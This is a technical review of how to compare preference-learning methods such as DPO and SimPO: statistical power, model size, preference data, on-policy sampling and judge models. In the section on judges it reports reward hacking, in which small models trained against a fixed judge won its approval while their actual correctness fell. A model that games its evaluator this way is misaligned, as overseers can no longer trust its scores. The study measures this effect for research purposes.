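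The 7-billion-parameter runs date from before Li fixed a bug that made different seeds produce the same model, so each method effectively has one run at this size. Under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by 26 of 1,319 problems, or about 2 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the choice of test problems alone would give that lead a standard error of about 1.4 points. Training variation adds more uncertainty, so chance could easily produce a lead this large.

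**LoRA.** In the main comparison, Li fully fine-tuned the models of up to 3 billion parameters but trained the 7-billion model only with LoRA. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li also trained the 3-billion model with LoRA. The scores were similar, at 18.0% instead of 18.4% for SFT and 16.0% instead of 14.4% for DPO, and SimPO scored 6.90% both times. Li concludes that model size caused the reversal. But these are strict scores, which format errors dominate at 3 billion, and LoRA could still matter at 7 billion, where Li had no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. SimPO's identical scores could be a coincidence, but they should be checked in the same way as identical scores across seeds.

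Model size may not be the only difference between the runs. With LoRA on one GPU, training took 12 to 13 minutes at 3 billion parameters and about 330 to 360 minutes for SFT, DPO and SimPO at 7 billion. A model 2.3 times as large should not need more than 25 times as long, so the 7-billion runs may have differed in length or in some other way. The evaluation prompts also differed, with no solved examples for the 0.5-billion models and eight for the 1.5- and 7-billion models.

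Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO all used a β of 0.1. But β plays a different role in each method, so giving it the same value doesn't make their settings equivalent. In SimPO, β multiplies $m$, the difference in average log-probability per token between the chosen and rejected answers. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the model reaches the intended margin only when 0.1$m$ = 0.5, so $m$ must be 5. The chosen answer's tokens would then have to be about $e^5$, or 148, times as probable as the rejected answer's (as a geometric average). Two fluent answers to the same problem are unlikely to differ that much.

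As a result, the slope of SimPO's loss barely shrinks as training succeeds. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* gives this slope as $-\beta\sigma(\gamma - \beta m)$, which is −0.062 when $m$ is 0 and −0.060 when $m$ is 1. SimPO also has no reference model to restrain the trained model. Its poor scores on the small models could therefore come partly from these settings, in which case Li measured an interaction between size and one configuration of SimPO. A sweep over β and γ at each size would show whether this is so.

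SFT's learning rate may also have been unsuitable at 7 billion parameters, where SFT gained only 0.6 points. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, SFT with plain LoRA did badly at a rate 20 times higher than Li's and well at a rate about 1,000 times higher. But Li's 3-billion-parameter model learned about as much with LoRA as without it at the same low rate. Another possible cause is that a model that already solves 76% of the problems has little to gain from imitating the reference solutions.

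Li's results therefore show only that, with these settings, SimPO was much worse than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and within about 4 points of it at 7 billion, and that SFT led at the smaller size but not at the larger. That is still reason to doubt any ranking from a single small model, and Li's first recommendation is to test at the size that will be deployed.

### No significant winner among the DPO variants

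None of the 19 variants in Li's set of 100 runs significantly outperformed plain DPO, which averaged 49.8% over its five seeds. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point and that practitioners can safely stay with DPO. However, the lack of a significant improvement can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect one.

The best variant, ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss, averaged 53.9%. Its lead of 4.1 points has a p-value of 0.013, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But with 19 comparisons, at least one variant would probably pass that threshold by luck, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (0.05/19 = 0.0026). Neither ORPO nor the runner-up, DPOP, which led by 3.9 points with a p-value of 0.019, meets the corrected threshold. SimPO's difference is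 significant at that threshold, but SimPO scored 11.5 points lower.

The correction is reasonable, but it leaves the experiment with little power, or chance of detecting a real difference. Li states that five seeds give 80% power for an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1 point. A standard calculation for two groups of five gives only about 20% at the usual threshold and about 2% at the corrected one. For 80% power at the corrected threshold, the true difference would have to be about 3.4 standard deviations, or roughly 6 points given the variation Li measured for DPO and ORPO. Even if ORPO's true lead were the 4.1 points measured, a repeat of the experiment would pass the corrected threshold less than half the time.

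Li's later runs, made after the seed bug was fixed, also suggest differences larger than 1 point. Three IPO runs scored between 52.0% and 52.5%, and three DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. IPO's average lead is 3.2 points. In the set of 100 runs, 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss for all five seeds, although the reported accuracies varied. It is unclear what that variation measures.

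Researchers who want to show that two methods are practically equal need a different test. They decide on the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points, and then check whether the confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. To detect a real 2-point difference at Li's corrected threshold, they need more than 30 runs per method if runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. They can use fewer runs by picking the two or three most promising variants with a few seeds, then comparing only those with DPO on new seeds. With three comparisons, the corrected threshold is 0.017 instead of 0.0026.

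The variants also need testing at more than one model size. Li recommends plain DPO based on results at 1.5 billion parameters, but recommends SimPO for models of 7 billion or more, although SimPO came last at 1.5 billion. ORPO and DPOP could also perform better or worse on a larger model.

### Scores outside the training task

The spread between five methods fell from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH, and Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But none of the models trained on MATH problems, and the five scores there (26.5% to 27.0%) are too close to rank. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so SimPO's rise from last on GSM8K to second on MATH is uninformative. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged within 0.3 points of the untrained one.

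These results fit a simpler explanation, that training on school mathematics changed little else. Li would have had to train on MATH-style problems to find out whether the choice of method matters for MATH. SimPO alone also accounts for more than half of the GSM8K spread, which is 8.9 points without it.

Evaluating on a new benchmark is a weaker test than training on a new dataset. It shows whether the effects of one training run extend to other tasks, but not whether the method would still outperform the alternatives if the models were trained on other data.

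### Changing the preference data

The most systematic evidence on datasets comes from studies that keep DPO fixed and vary the data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on each of five public datasets, with the same training settings throughout, and averaged the scores from 14 benchmarks. The averages over all eight models in this table follow from their results:

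| Dataset | Preference pairs | Average score | Rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 | 47.4 | 1 on every model |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 | 46.2 | 2 or 3 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 | 45.4 | 2 to 5 |
| HelpSteer | about 10,700 | 44.7 | 3 to 5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | over 55,000 | 44.7 | 4 or 5 |
| None (SFT model only) | – | 44.3 | – |

(The ORPO mix is a dataset named after the method, but here the models trained on it with DPO.)

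The rank correlation between pairs of these models averages 0.72, compared with −0.20 for the methods in Li's study across the three pairs of sizes. A laboratory could have some confidence that TuluDPO would also beat the other four on a ninth model of similar size.

Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the model. The ORPO mix beats UltraFeedback on three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and loses on all four smaller ones. On SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the ORPO mix reduced the average score from 46.6 to 45.7, while UltraFeedback raised it to 49.6. Model size could explain this pattern, but most of the models also come from different families. OLMo 2 is the only family with two sizes, and UltraFeedback wins at both, by 0.9 points at 1 billion parameters and 0.2 at 7 billion. One pair of sizes is not enough to separate the effect of size from that of family.

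Dataset size is a bigger problem for interpreting TuluDPO's success. TuluDPO has about 25 times as many pairs as HelpSteer, and it includes data from UltraFeedback. With fixed settings, more data also means more training updates. The experiment shows that TuluDPO is a good dataset to download, but not whether its pairs are better on average than those in the other datasets.

The ranking also varies between tasks. On the 8-billion Llama model, Code-Preference-Pairs gave the best result on the programming test HumanEval (70.7%, against 67.2% for TuluDPO). But it reduced the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0% to 45.1%. A team that used only this dataset and a programming benchmark could mistake an improvement in programming for a general one.

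Djuhera and colleagues then built their own mixture from the five datasets. A first version with 170,000 pairs beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models, usually by less than a point. After studying its weaknesses on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, they added examples to make a 190,000-pair version, which beat TuluDPO on all eight. The gain averaged 2.3 points on the two models that had guided the changes and 1.4 on the other six. The smaller figure is the better estimate for a new model, but it may still be somewhat high, because the same benchmarks had revealed the weaknesses. Researchers can check for overfitting to the models used in development, with little extra effort, by setting aside other models from the start, as this comparison did in effect.

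In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested the more specific claim that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. They trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two prompt sets, 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt. The team then held either the chosen or the rejected answer constant and varied the other, with three seeds for most results. The table shows win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The SFT model scored 12.7%.

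| What varied | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer, from low to best quality (rejected always the worst) | 15.2% to 20.9% | 25.8% to 36.5% |
| Rejected answer, from high to worst quality (chosen always the best) | 19.2% to 20.9% | 33.6% to 36.5% |

Improving the chosen answer added 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on the other prompt set. Varying the rejected answer made a difference of at most 2.9 and 1.7 points, respectively. The chosen answer therefore mattered more on both prompt sets, although improving it helped almost twice as much on UltraFeedback.

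A secondary finding is less consistent across datasets. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend in results as the rejected answer gets worse. That is true on Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback, results improved with each step down in the rejected answer's quality on three of the five benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. The differences are small, and a team with only one of these datasets could reasonably have reached either conclusion, depending on which one it had.

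Whether DPO helps can also depend on the prompts. With the best answers as chosen and the worst as rejected, DPO on UltraFeedback raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3% to 77.4%, while DPO on Open Assistant 2 lowered it to 72.3%. Because the UltraFeedback set is nine times larger, the difference could again come from the amount of data as well as its content.

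In a further test on UltraFeedback, the team kept the chosen answers the same and widened the quality gap by using worse rejected answers. This added only 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, while using better chosen answers with a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points. All these results come from one model at one size, so it is unknown whether the chosen answer matters as much for a model with 1 billion or 70 billion parameters. Delta Learning, a method that trains on pairs of fairly weak answers, has nevertheless been used in a released model.

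Both studies vary the data only under DPO. A team with a new method has to run both it and the baseline on every dataset to learn whether the gap between them holds. If both methods gain 5 points from better data, there is no interaction between method and data, and the original conclusion stands.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

Few university groups can train at a laboratory's scale, so they may try to extrapolate from smaller models. Li notes that the best-known studies of how performance scales with size, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), deal with pretraining. Pretraining curves describe one quantity that changes smoothly, while researchers comparing preference-learning methods have to predict the gap between two methods, which is often small and noisy.

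Li's figures show how badly such a prediction can go. The simplest model assumes that every doubling in size changes the gap by the same amount. Going from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters is one doubling, and going from 3 to 7 billion is about 1.22 doublings. The prediction for 7 billion is then:

$$\hat{G}(7) = G(3) + 1.22\,[G(3) - G(1.5)]$$

Applied to the gap between SimPO and DPO under each scoring rule, it gives:

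| Scoring | Predicted gap at 7B | Measured gap at 7B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | −11.8 | +2.0 | 13.8 |
| Flexible | +3.0 | −4.0 | 7.0 |
| Higher of the two | +4.2 | +0.8 | 3.4 |

With strict scores, the line predicts that SimPO will fall further behind, but it comes out ahead. This is unsurprising, because strict scores don't rise steadily with size even for the untrained models. They go from 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 31.2%, then down to 10.7% and up to 75.8%, and no smooth curve in size could have predicted the last two values. The combined score does better, but its prediction of the gap is still off by more than 3 points. It was also chosen after the results were known, so its smaller error may be partly luck.

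A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the trend is reliable. With four model sizes, a team can fit the line to the three smaller ones and write down a prediction before training the largest. If the measured gap falls within the predicted range, the team has some reason to extend the line a little further, perhaps to a model two or three times larger. Extending it from 8 billion parameters to 400 billion would mean nearly six more doublings, with no data to show whether the trend continues.

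Repeating the comparison across model sizes only works if the small runs are well tuned. For example, a curve fitted to Xin's untuned weight-decay runs would have predicted the wrong trend.

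## Collecting comparisons from the model being trained

Fair tuning and repeated runs show how well a method works with a given kind of preference pair, but a laboratory may use a different kind. Public datasets mostly contain answers from models other than the one being trained. Meta, for example, instead collected new answers from its current models in every round. A university group can do this on a smaller scale by sampling answers from its own SFT checkpoint and having a judge score them. This takes more work than downloading a dataset, and it doesn't always produce a better model.

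### Why the source of the answers should matter

Pan and colleagues derived the model that DPO would reach if it minimised its loss perfectly. If the chosen answers come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, it is:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10. An answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones then gains a factor of about 1,000 over one equally common in both.

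The ratio is informative only about answers that occur in the data. Suppose a model usually writes short, vague answers, and the preference pairs compare long essays by two other models. Training then gives no direct signal about which short answers are better, so any improvement must come from generalisation. On-policy pairs compare answers that the model itself writes, including its typical mistakes.

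But a weak model's own answers may all be poor, in which case even the best of four is a poor example to learn from. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the chosen answer matters most, which favours using answers from a stronger model. Lambert describes on-policy collection as an important assumption in practice, but concedes the need for it is not well documented.

### From prompts to preference pairs

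The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose prompts that match the intended use, and set some aside for testing.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the SFT checkpoint.
3. Add answers from other models, if the study calls for them.
4. Have people or a judge model score the answers.
5. Pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.
6. Drop pairs with a small score gap or very different lengths.
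7. Train on the remaining pairs.
8. Decide whether to sample new answers from the updated model and repeat.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a current version of this procedure. LLM-jp-4 is a pair of openly documented Japanese models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Their post-training consists of SFT and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. The recipe in *Tulu 3*, from 2024, relies much more on other models:

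| Step | *Tulu 3* | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Used and unused prompts from the SFT sources, plus other datasets | Mostly a random sample of SFT prompts, plus safety prompts |
| Answers | Four per prompt from a pool of models; for some prompts, one of the two answers in a pair comes from the SFT model | Four per prompt, all from the SFT model |
| Judge | GPT-4o, from 1 to 5 on four qualities | gpt-oss-120b, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness |
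| Chosen answer | Highest average score | Highest score |
| Rejected answer | Random choice among lower-scoring answers | Lowest score |
| Filters | Rejected answer only has to score lower | Best score above 6, gap of at least 2, length ratio of at most 1.5 |
| Pairs for the 8B model | 271,409 | 154,561 |

**Prompts.** New prompts help more than extra pairs from old ones. *Tulu 3* expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by using every possible pair of the four answers to each prompt, and average performance hardly changed. Prompts the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, although the best mix contained both.

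**Number and variety of answers.** If the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03 and the best of eight 1.42. Going from four to eight therefore takes twice the compute but brings a smaller improvement than going from two to four. Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely next tokens. A lower temperature would make the answers more alike.

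**Filters.** Requiring a best score above 6 ensures that the judge considers the chosen answer reasonably good. It also removes the prompts on which the model does worst, where answers from a stronger model could help most. For safety prompts, Liu and colleagues instead required a best score above 3 out of 5 and a gap of at least 1. They evaluated only the final models, so their results don't show how much DPO or any of these filters contributed.

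### Sampling and labelling 50,000 prompts

Generating four answers to each of 50,000 prompts gives 200,000 answers, or 100 million tokens at 500 tokens per answer. A judge that scores each answer separately makes 200,000 calls, which would cost less than $2,000 at Lambert's estimate of under a cent per judgment. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. Human labels for all of them would cost $300,000 to $3 million at $1 to $10 each. If a team pays people to label, it would be more sensible to show them one pair per prompt, which would cost $50,000 to $500,000.

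Filtering can then remove most of the data. The shares below are invented, but the filters are those of LLM-jp-4, with one pair per prompt:

| Stage | Share kept | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer paired with worst | – | 50,000 |
| Best score above 6 | 80% | 40,000 |
| Gap of at least 2 | 50% | 20,000 |
| Length ratio of at most 1.5 | 75% | 15,000 |

At 256 pairs per update, the batch size Liu and colleagues used, 15,000 pairs last for only 59 updates. To get 50,000 pairs at the same rates, the team would need about 167,000 prompts and 667,000 answers. A pilot with 1,000 prompts is enough to estimate the shares before the team pays for the full run.

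### Signs that the pairs are going wrong

**Near-identical answers.** When the chosen and rejected answers are the same, their terms in the DPO loss cancel and the model learns nothing. An early warning of this problem is that few pairs pass the gap filter. For one mathematics source, Liu and colleagues obtained 5,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model when it reasoned briefly or moderately before answering, but only 874 when it reasoned at length. Longer reasoning may have made most answers correct, and so equal in score, though other filters could have contributed. Harder prompts, more samples or an answer from another model would widen the gap. Lowering the threshold would keep more pairs, but judge errors would determine which answer was preferred in more of them.

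**Length drift.** A limit on the length ratio doesn't prevent a consistent length bias. If every chosen answer were 40% longer than the rejected one, every pair would pass a limit of 1.5, and the model would still learn to write longer answers. The team should also check how often the chosen answer is the longer one, and track answer length on a fixed set of prompts during training. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers became 29% longer after two rounds of on-policy DPO. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 26.1 points, but by only 19.9 after correction for length.

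**Stale data.** As the model improves, its old answers become less typical of it. A simple check is to sample new answers to a few hundred training prompts and have the judge compare them with the old chosen answers. If the new ones usually win, the model has little left to learn from the old pairs. If the judge is a reward model trained on old answers, it can become less accurate on new ones, so the team may need new labels for it as well as new answers.

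### Evidence for fresh answers

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, made an early case for sampling during training. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judgment to relabel four public datasets. Their offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter model on these fixed pairs with the IPO loss. Their online runs used the same loss, but the model being trained wrote the answers, and a second preference model, trained on the relabelled pairs, chose between them.

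The team compared the two approaches at equal KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Its advantage was clearest on summarisation and helpfulness. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because the team swept learning rate, β and training length for those runs but used one fixed configuration for the online runs.

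Three further tests narrowed down the cause:

- The team saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This closed little of the gap, except on one dataset, so having the same answers was not enough. Light shuffling did no harm, which suggests that slightly stale answers are acceptable.
- Pairs written entirely by the finished online model, which was much better than the SFT model, gave poor results.
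- Replacing one of two answers from later models with an answer from the SFT model improved the results.

These results support on-policy data, but the models were small and old even for 2024, and the preferences were simulated. The online advantage shrank slowly as the trained model grew to 11 billion parameters.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how often to resample with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used 1,000 real-traffic prompts and paired the answers that an open reward model scored highest and lowest. Even their offline run used answers from the starting model, so all the runs were on-policy at the start and differed in how quickly the answers became stale. The scores below come from a GPT-4 judge:

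| New answers come from a model updated | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model, before DPO) | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Never | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Every 10 training steps | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Every 5 training steps | 78.7% | 58.5 |
| Every training step | 83.1% | 62.8 |

Updating every 10 steps captured nearly all of the benefit. Its lead over the offline run was smaller on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where it scored 43.0, compared with 38.2 for the offline run and 50.4 for updating at every step. On mathematics problems with checkable answers, even updating every 100 steps was enough, scoring 58.9% on Math500, compared with 58.7% for updating at every step and 53.7% for the offline run.

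A group that can't sample during training can work in rounds. It could split the 50,000 prompts into three parts and sample answers to each part from the latest checkpoint. The total number of answers stays at 200,000, but two thirds of them come from an updated model.

### When answers from other models work better

*Tulu 3* tested on-policy data directly on its 8-billion-parameter model, using the same prompts for three sets of preference pairs. In the first set, both answers in each pair came from other models. In the second, which the paper calls strictly on-policy, one answer came from the SFT model and the other from another model. The third set combined both kinds of pair. Including the SFT model's answers improved the average score over the purely off-policy set. But no pair had both answers from the SFT model, so the test is stronger evidence for mixing its answers with other models'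 answers than for using purely on-policy data. In the 8-billion model's final training data, only about 7% of the pairs are labelled on-policy.

*AIR* (2025) filled this gap using the same Tülu 3 SFT model. For each prompt, it collected four answers from the model and four from external models, then built four pairs under each strategy, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same across strategies. Pairing the model's own answers with external ones beat purely off-policy pairs by 1.38 points and purely on-policy pairs by 2.56, which puts purely on-policy data about 1.2 points behind purely off-policy data. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) also reports a benefit from mixing. It draws answers from the SFT model and an external dataset with equal probability, and uses the same amount of data for every method.

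If the external answer nearly always wins in mixed pairs, the model can reduce the loss by learning to recognise another model's style. Pan and colleagues show that online DPO amounts to SFT on the chosen answers in a simplified setting where the chosen answers are good and fixed, and the rejected answers come from the model itself. A study should therefore report how often the model's own answer wins.

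Sun and colleagues found that the better source depends on the starting model. They took prompts and off-policy answers from UltraFeedback, had one judge (PairRM) label both kinds of data, and trained three models for two rounds. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
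| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training, did best with its own answers in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from other models' answers in the first round and much more from its own in the second. Phi-2's scores are too close to interpret. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 5% has a standard error of about 0.8 points.

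Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into an early stage, when diverse answers help most, and a later stage, when high-quality answers do. A simpler explanation is that Zephyr's own answers were too weak to learn much from until the first round had improved them. Either explanation would fit the result in *AIR*, where the starting model had also been through SFT only. Both suggest using external or mixed pairs in the first round and the model's own answers after that, but three models are too few to establish when to switch.

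Other evidence also suggests that off-policy pairs can work well. TuluDPO, which consists mostly of other models' answers, raised the average score by 3.1 points across the eight models in Djuhera and colleagues' study. Delta Learning shows that these other models need not be strong, provided that one answer in each pair is reliably better than the other.

Public pairs may nevertheless become less useful as the trained model gets stronger. The best *Tulu 3* mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 on the 70-billion one. The team suspects this is because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than the team's 70-billion model. If so, a university study on a small SFT model could find public pairs good enough even though they would be inadequate for a laboratory's much stronger model.

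### Random selection of pairs

A team that can't label every pair could try to label only the most informative ones, an approach called active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, April 2026) compared this with random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with LoRA, on 10,000 examples per setting, and used judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5.

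Active selection didn't consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness with random selection, some runs collapsed, and the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points on average, depending on the judge. Active selection prevented almost all of this loss but didn't meaningfully raise the win rate. The study tested only one active method and no model above 7 billion parameters, so other methods or larger models could give a different result.

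With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points on general benchmarks. A rising win rate is therefore not enough to show that the pairs are good.

These results concern active selection, which decides what to label. They don't count against pairing the best answer with the worst, as LLM-jp-4 does, because LLM-jp-4 labels everything first and then uses the scores to choose pairs.

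### Comparing two methods on fresh data

On-policy data complicate the comparison between a new method and its baseline. In the first round, both start from the same SFT checkpoint and can train on identical pairs. From the second round on, each model generates its own answers, so a method that produces a better model early also gets better data. The first round therefore isolates the effect of the method, while later rounds are closer to how a laboratory would use it. A study should report both, using the same prompts, judge, filters and number of pairs for each method.

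The same problem arises in studies that compare several model sizes. If every model trains on answers from the smallest one, the data are on-policy only for that model. Liu and colleagues built a separate preference dataset for each of their two models, and a study of several sizes can do the same with a shared set of prompts.

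## Choosing and checking an open model as judge

A judge model can label the training pairs in a preference-learning study, and after training it can compare the new method's answers with the baseline's. Using the same model for both jobs is a problem because training pushes the language model towards whatever the labelling judge rewards, including its mistakes, and the same judge won't detect those mistakes in the evaluation.

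### Why evaluation needs a different judge

Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's true quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unrelated error, such as a liking for bullet points, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.25. A team samples four answers per prompt and takes the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer. How far the chosen answers appear to exceed the average depends on who measures them:

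| Measured by | Average lead of the chosen answers |
|---|---|
| The judge that selected them | 1.29 |
| Another judge whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's | 1.06 |
| Another judge with unrelated errors | 0.82 |
| True quality | 0.82 |

More than a third of the lead measured with the selecting judge comes from that judge's own error. A method that learns to use bullet points faster than the baseline would score higher with this judge even if its responses were no better.

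Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect on GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning, using a fixed judge's opinion of each solution as the reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps:

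| Judge | Solutions the judge accepts | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

A study that used the same judge for training and evaluation would have reported an improvement in every row. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Even the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

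The 0.5-billion model also failed to improve detectably when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so the judge caused the declines but not the lack of progress. Reinforcement learning gives a model many more chances to exploit a judge's mistakes than one round of DPO on fixed pairs. The harm from those mistakes should therefore be smaller in a simple DPO study, and grow as the team adds rounds of new answers labelled by the same judge.

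### What open weights offer and what they may cost

A team that stores an open judge's weights can rerun it years later, but the company behind a closed judge can change or withdraw it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 as a judge and had to switch to Gemini 2.0 for a follow-up experiment because 1.5 was no longer available.

Open weights can also make the labelled data easier to release, depending on the licence. When constructing training data for LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues excluded GPT and Claude because their terms restrict using outputs to train competing models. They also excluded Llama, whose weights are open but whose licence imposes naming rules and other conditions on models trained with its outputs. They applied the same rule to other people's datasets, even permissively licensed ones. A university group that wants laboratories to reuse its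 data should therefore check the judge's licence before labelling anything.

The most recent comparison of cost and accuracy comes from Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*. They compared judges' verdicts with people's votes on English prompts from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

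$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

| Judge | Weights | Kappa | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 0.17 | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Open | 0.15 | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.13 | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open | 0.12 | $0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | Closed | 0.17 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Closed | 0.11 | $0.36 |

The best open judge matched the best closed one at about half the price, but another open judge cost nine times as much as Gemini. Each kappa has a margin of error of about 0.03, so most of the differences in accuracy are uncertain.

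All the values are low. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, a kappa of 0.17 would mean 58.5% agreement. The 20 models that wrote the answers were strong and closely matched, which makes the choice hard for people too. When the researchers re-labelled 200 comparisons themselves, in French and English, their kappa with the original votes was only 0.2. They say the judges did better than this, but none of the English results above reaches 0.2.

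Both closed judges are small, inexpensive models, so the comparison doesn't show what a team loses by not using the strongest closed models. An older benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that this depends on the task. An open 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork had the highest overall score, 84.1, against 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini led on mathematics by 89.8 to 77.6.

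In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared their open 32-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o as a source of training labels. A model trained with DPO on the open judge's labels scored 7.60 out of 10 on the chat benchmark AlignBench, compared with 7.40 using GPT-4o's labels and 7.20 before DPO. But GPT-4o also scored the benchmark, and the open judge had been trained on GPT-4o's judgments, so the evaluation wasn't independent of either set of labels.

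A specialised judge may not be necessary. Lambert notes in *Lecture 7* that documented post-training recipes rarely use one, because leading general models are already trained heavily for judging. He makes an exception for tasks that depend on private data.

### Making judgments repeatable

Reproducing an evaluation takes more than open weights, because the verdict also depends on the prompt, the sampling settings and how much of a long answer the judge receives. The open-source tool JudgeArena runs several chat benchmarks, including AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, with any judge the user chooses. It saves the full command, judge prompt, order setting, length limits and software versions with every result.

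By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and JudgeArena converts the difference into a probability:

$$P(B\text{ beats }A) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big)$$

An answer scored 10 is given a 57% chance of beating one scored 9 and a 94% chance of beating one scored 1, so a narrow verdict counts for less than a clear one. With this method, Elo ratings of 20 models differed from ratings based on human votes by 54 points on average. A 54-point lead means winning about 58% of comparisons, so these ratings can distinguish a strong model from a weak one but may not distinguish two similar preference methods.

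Lushtaku and colleagues warn that scores from different versions of JudgeArena are probably not comparable, and that its scores don't match the benchmarks' published leaderboards. A team should therefore rerun the baseline rather than copy its score from another paper. The researchers also point out that someone could adjust the judge's settings until a favoured method wins, so the team should specify the judge and its prompt in the plan it writes before the search starts. The judge needs a separate check in languages other than English, because in three of the languages tested, the researchers couldn't rule out that the judges agreed with people only by chance.

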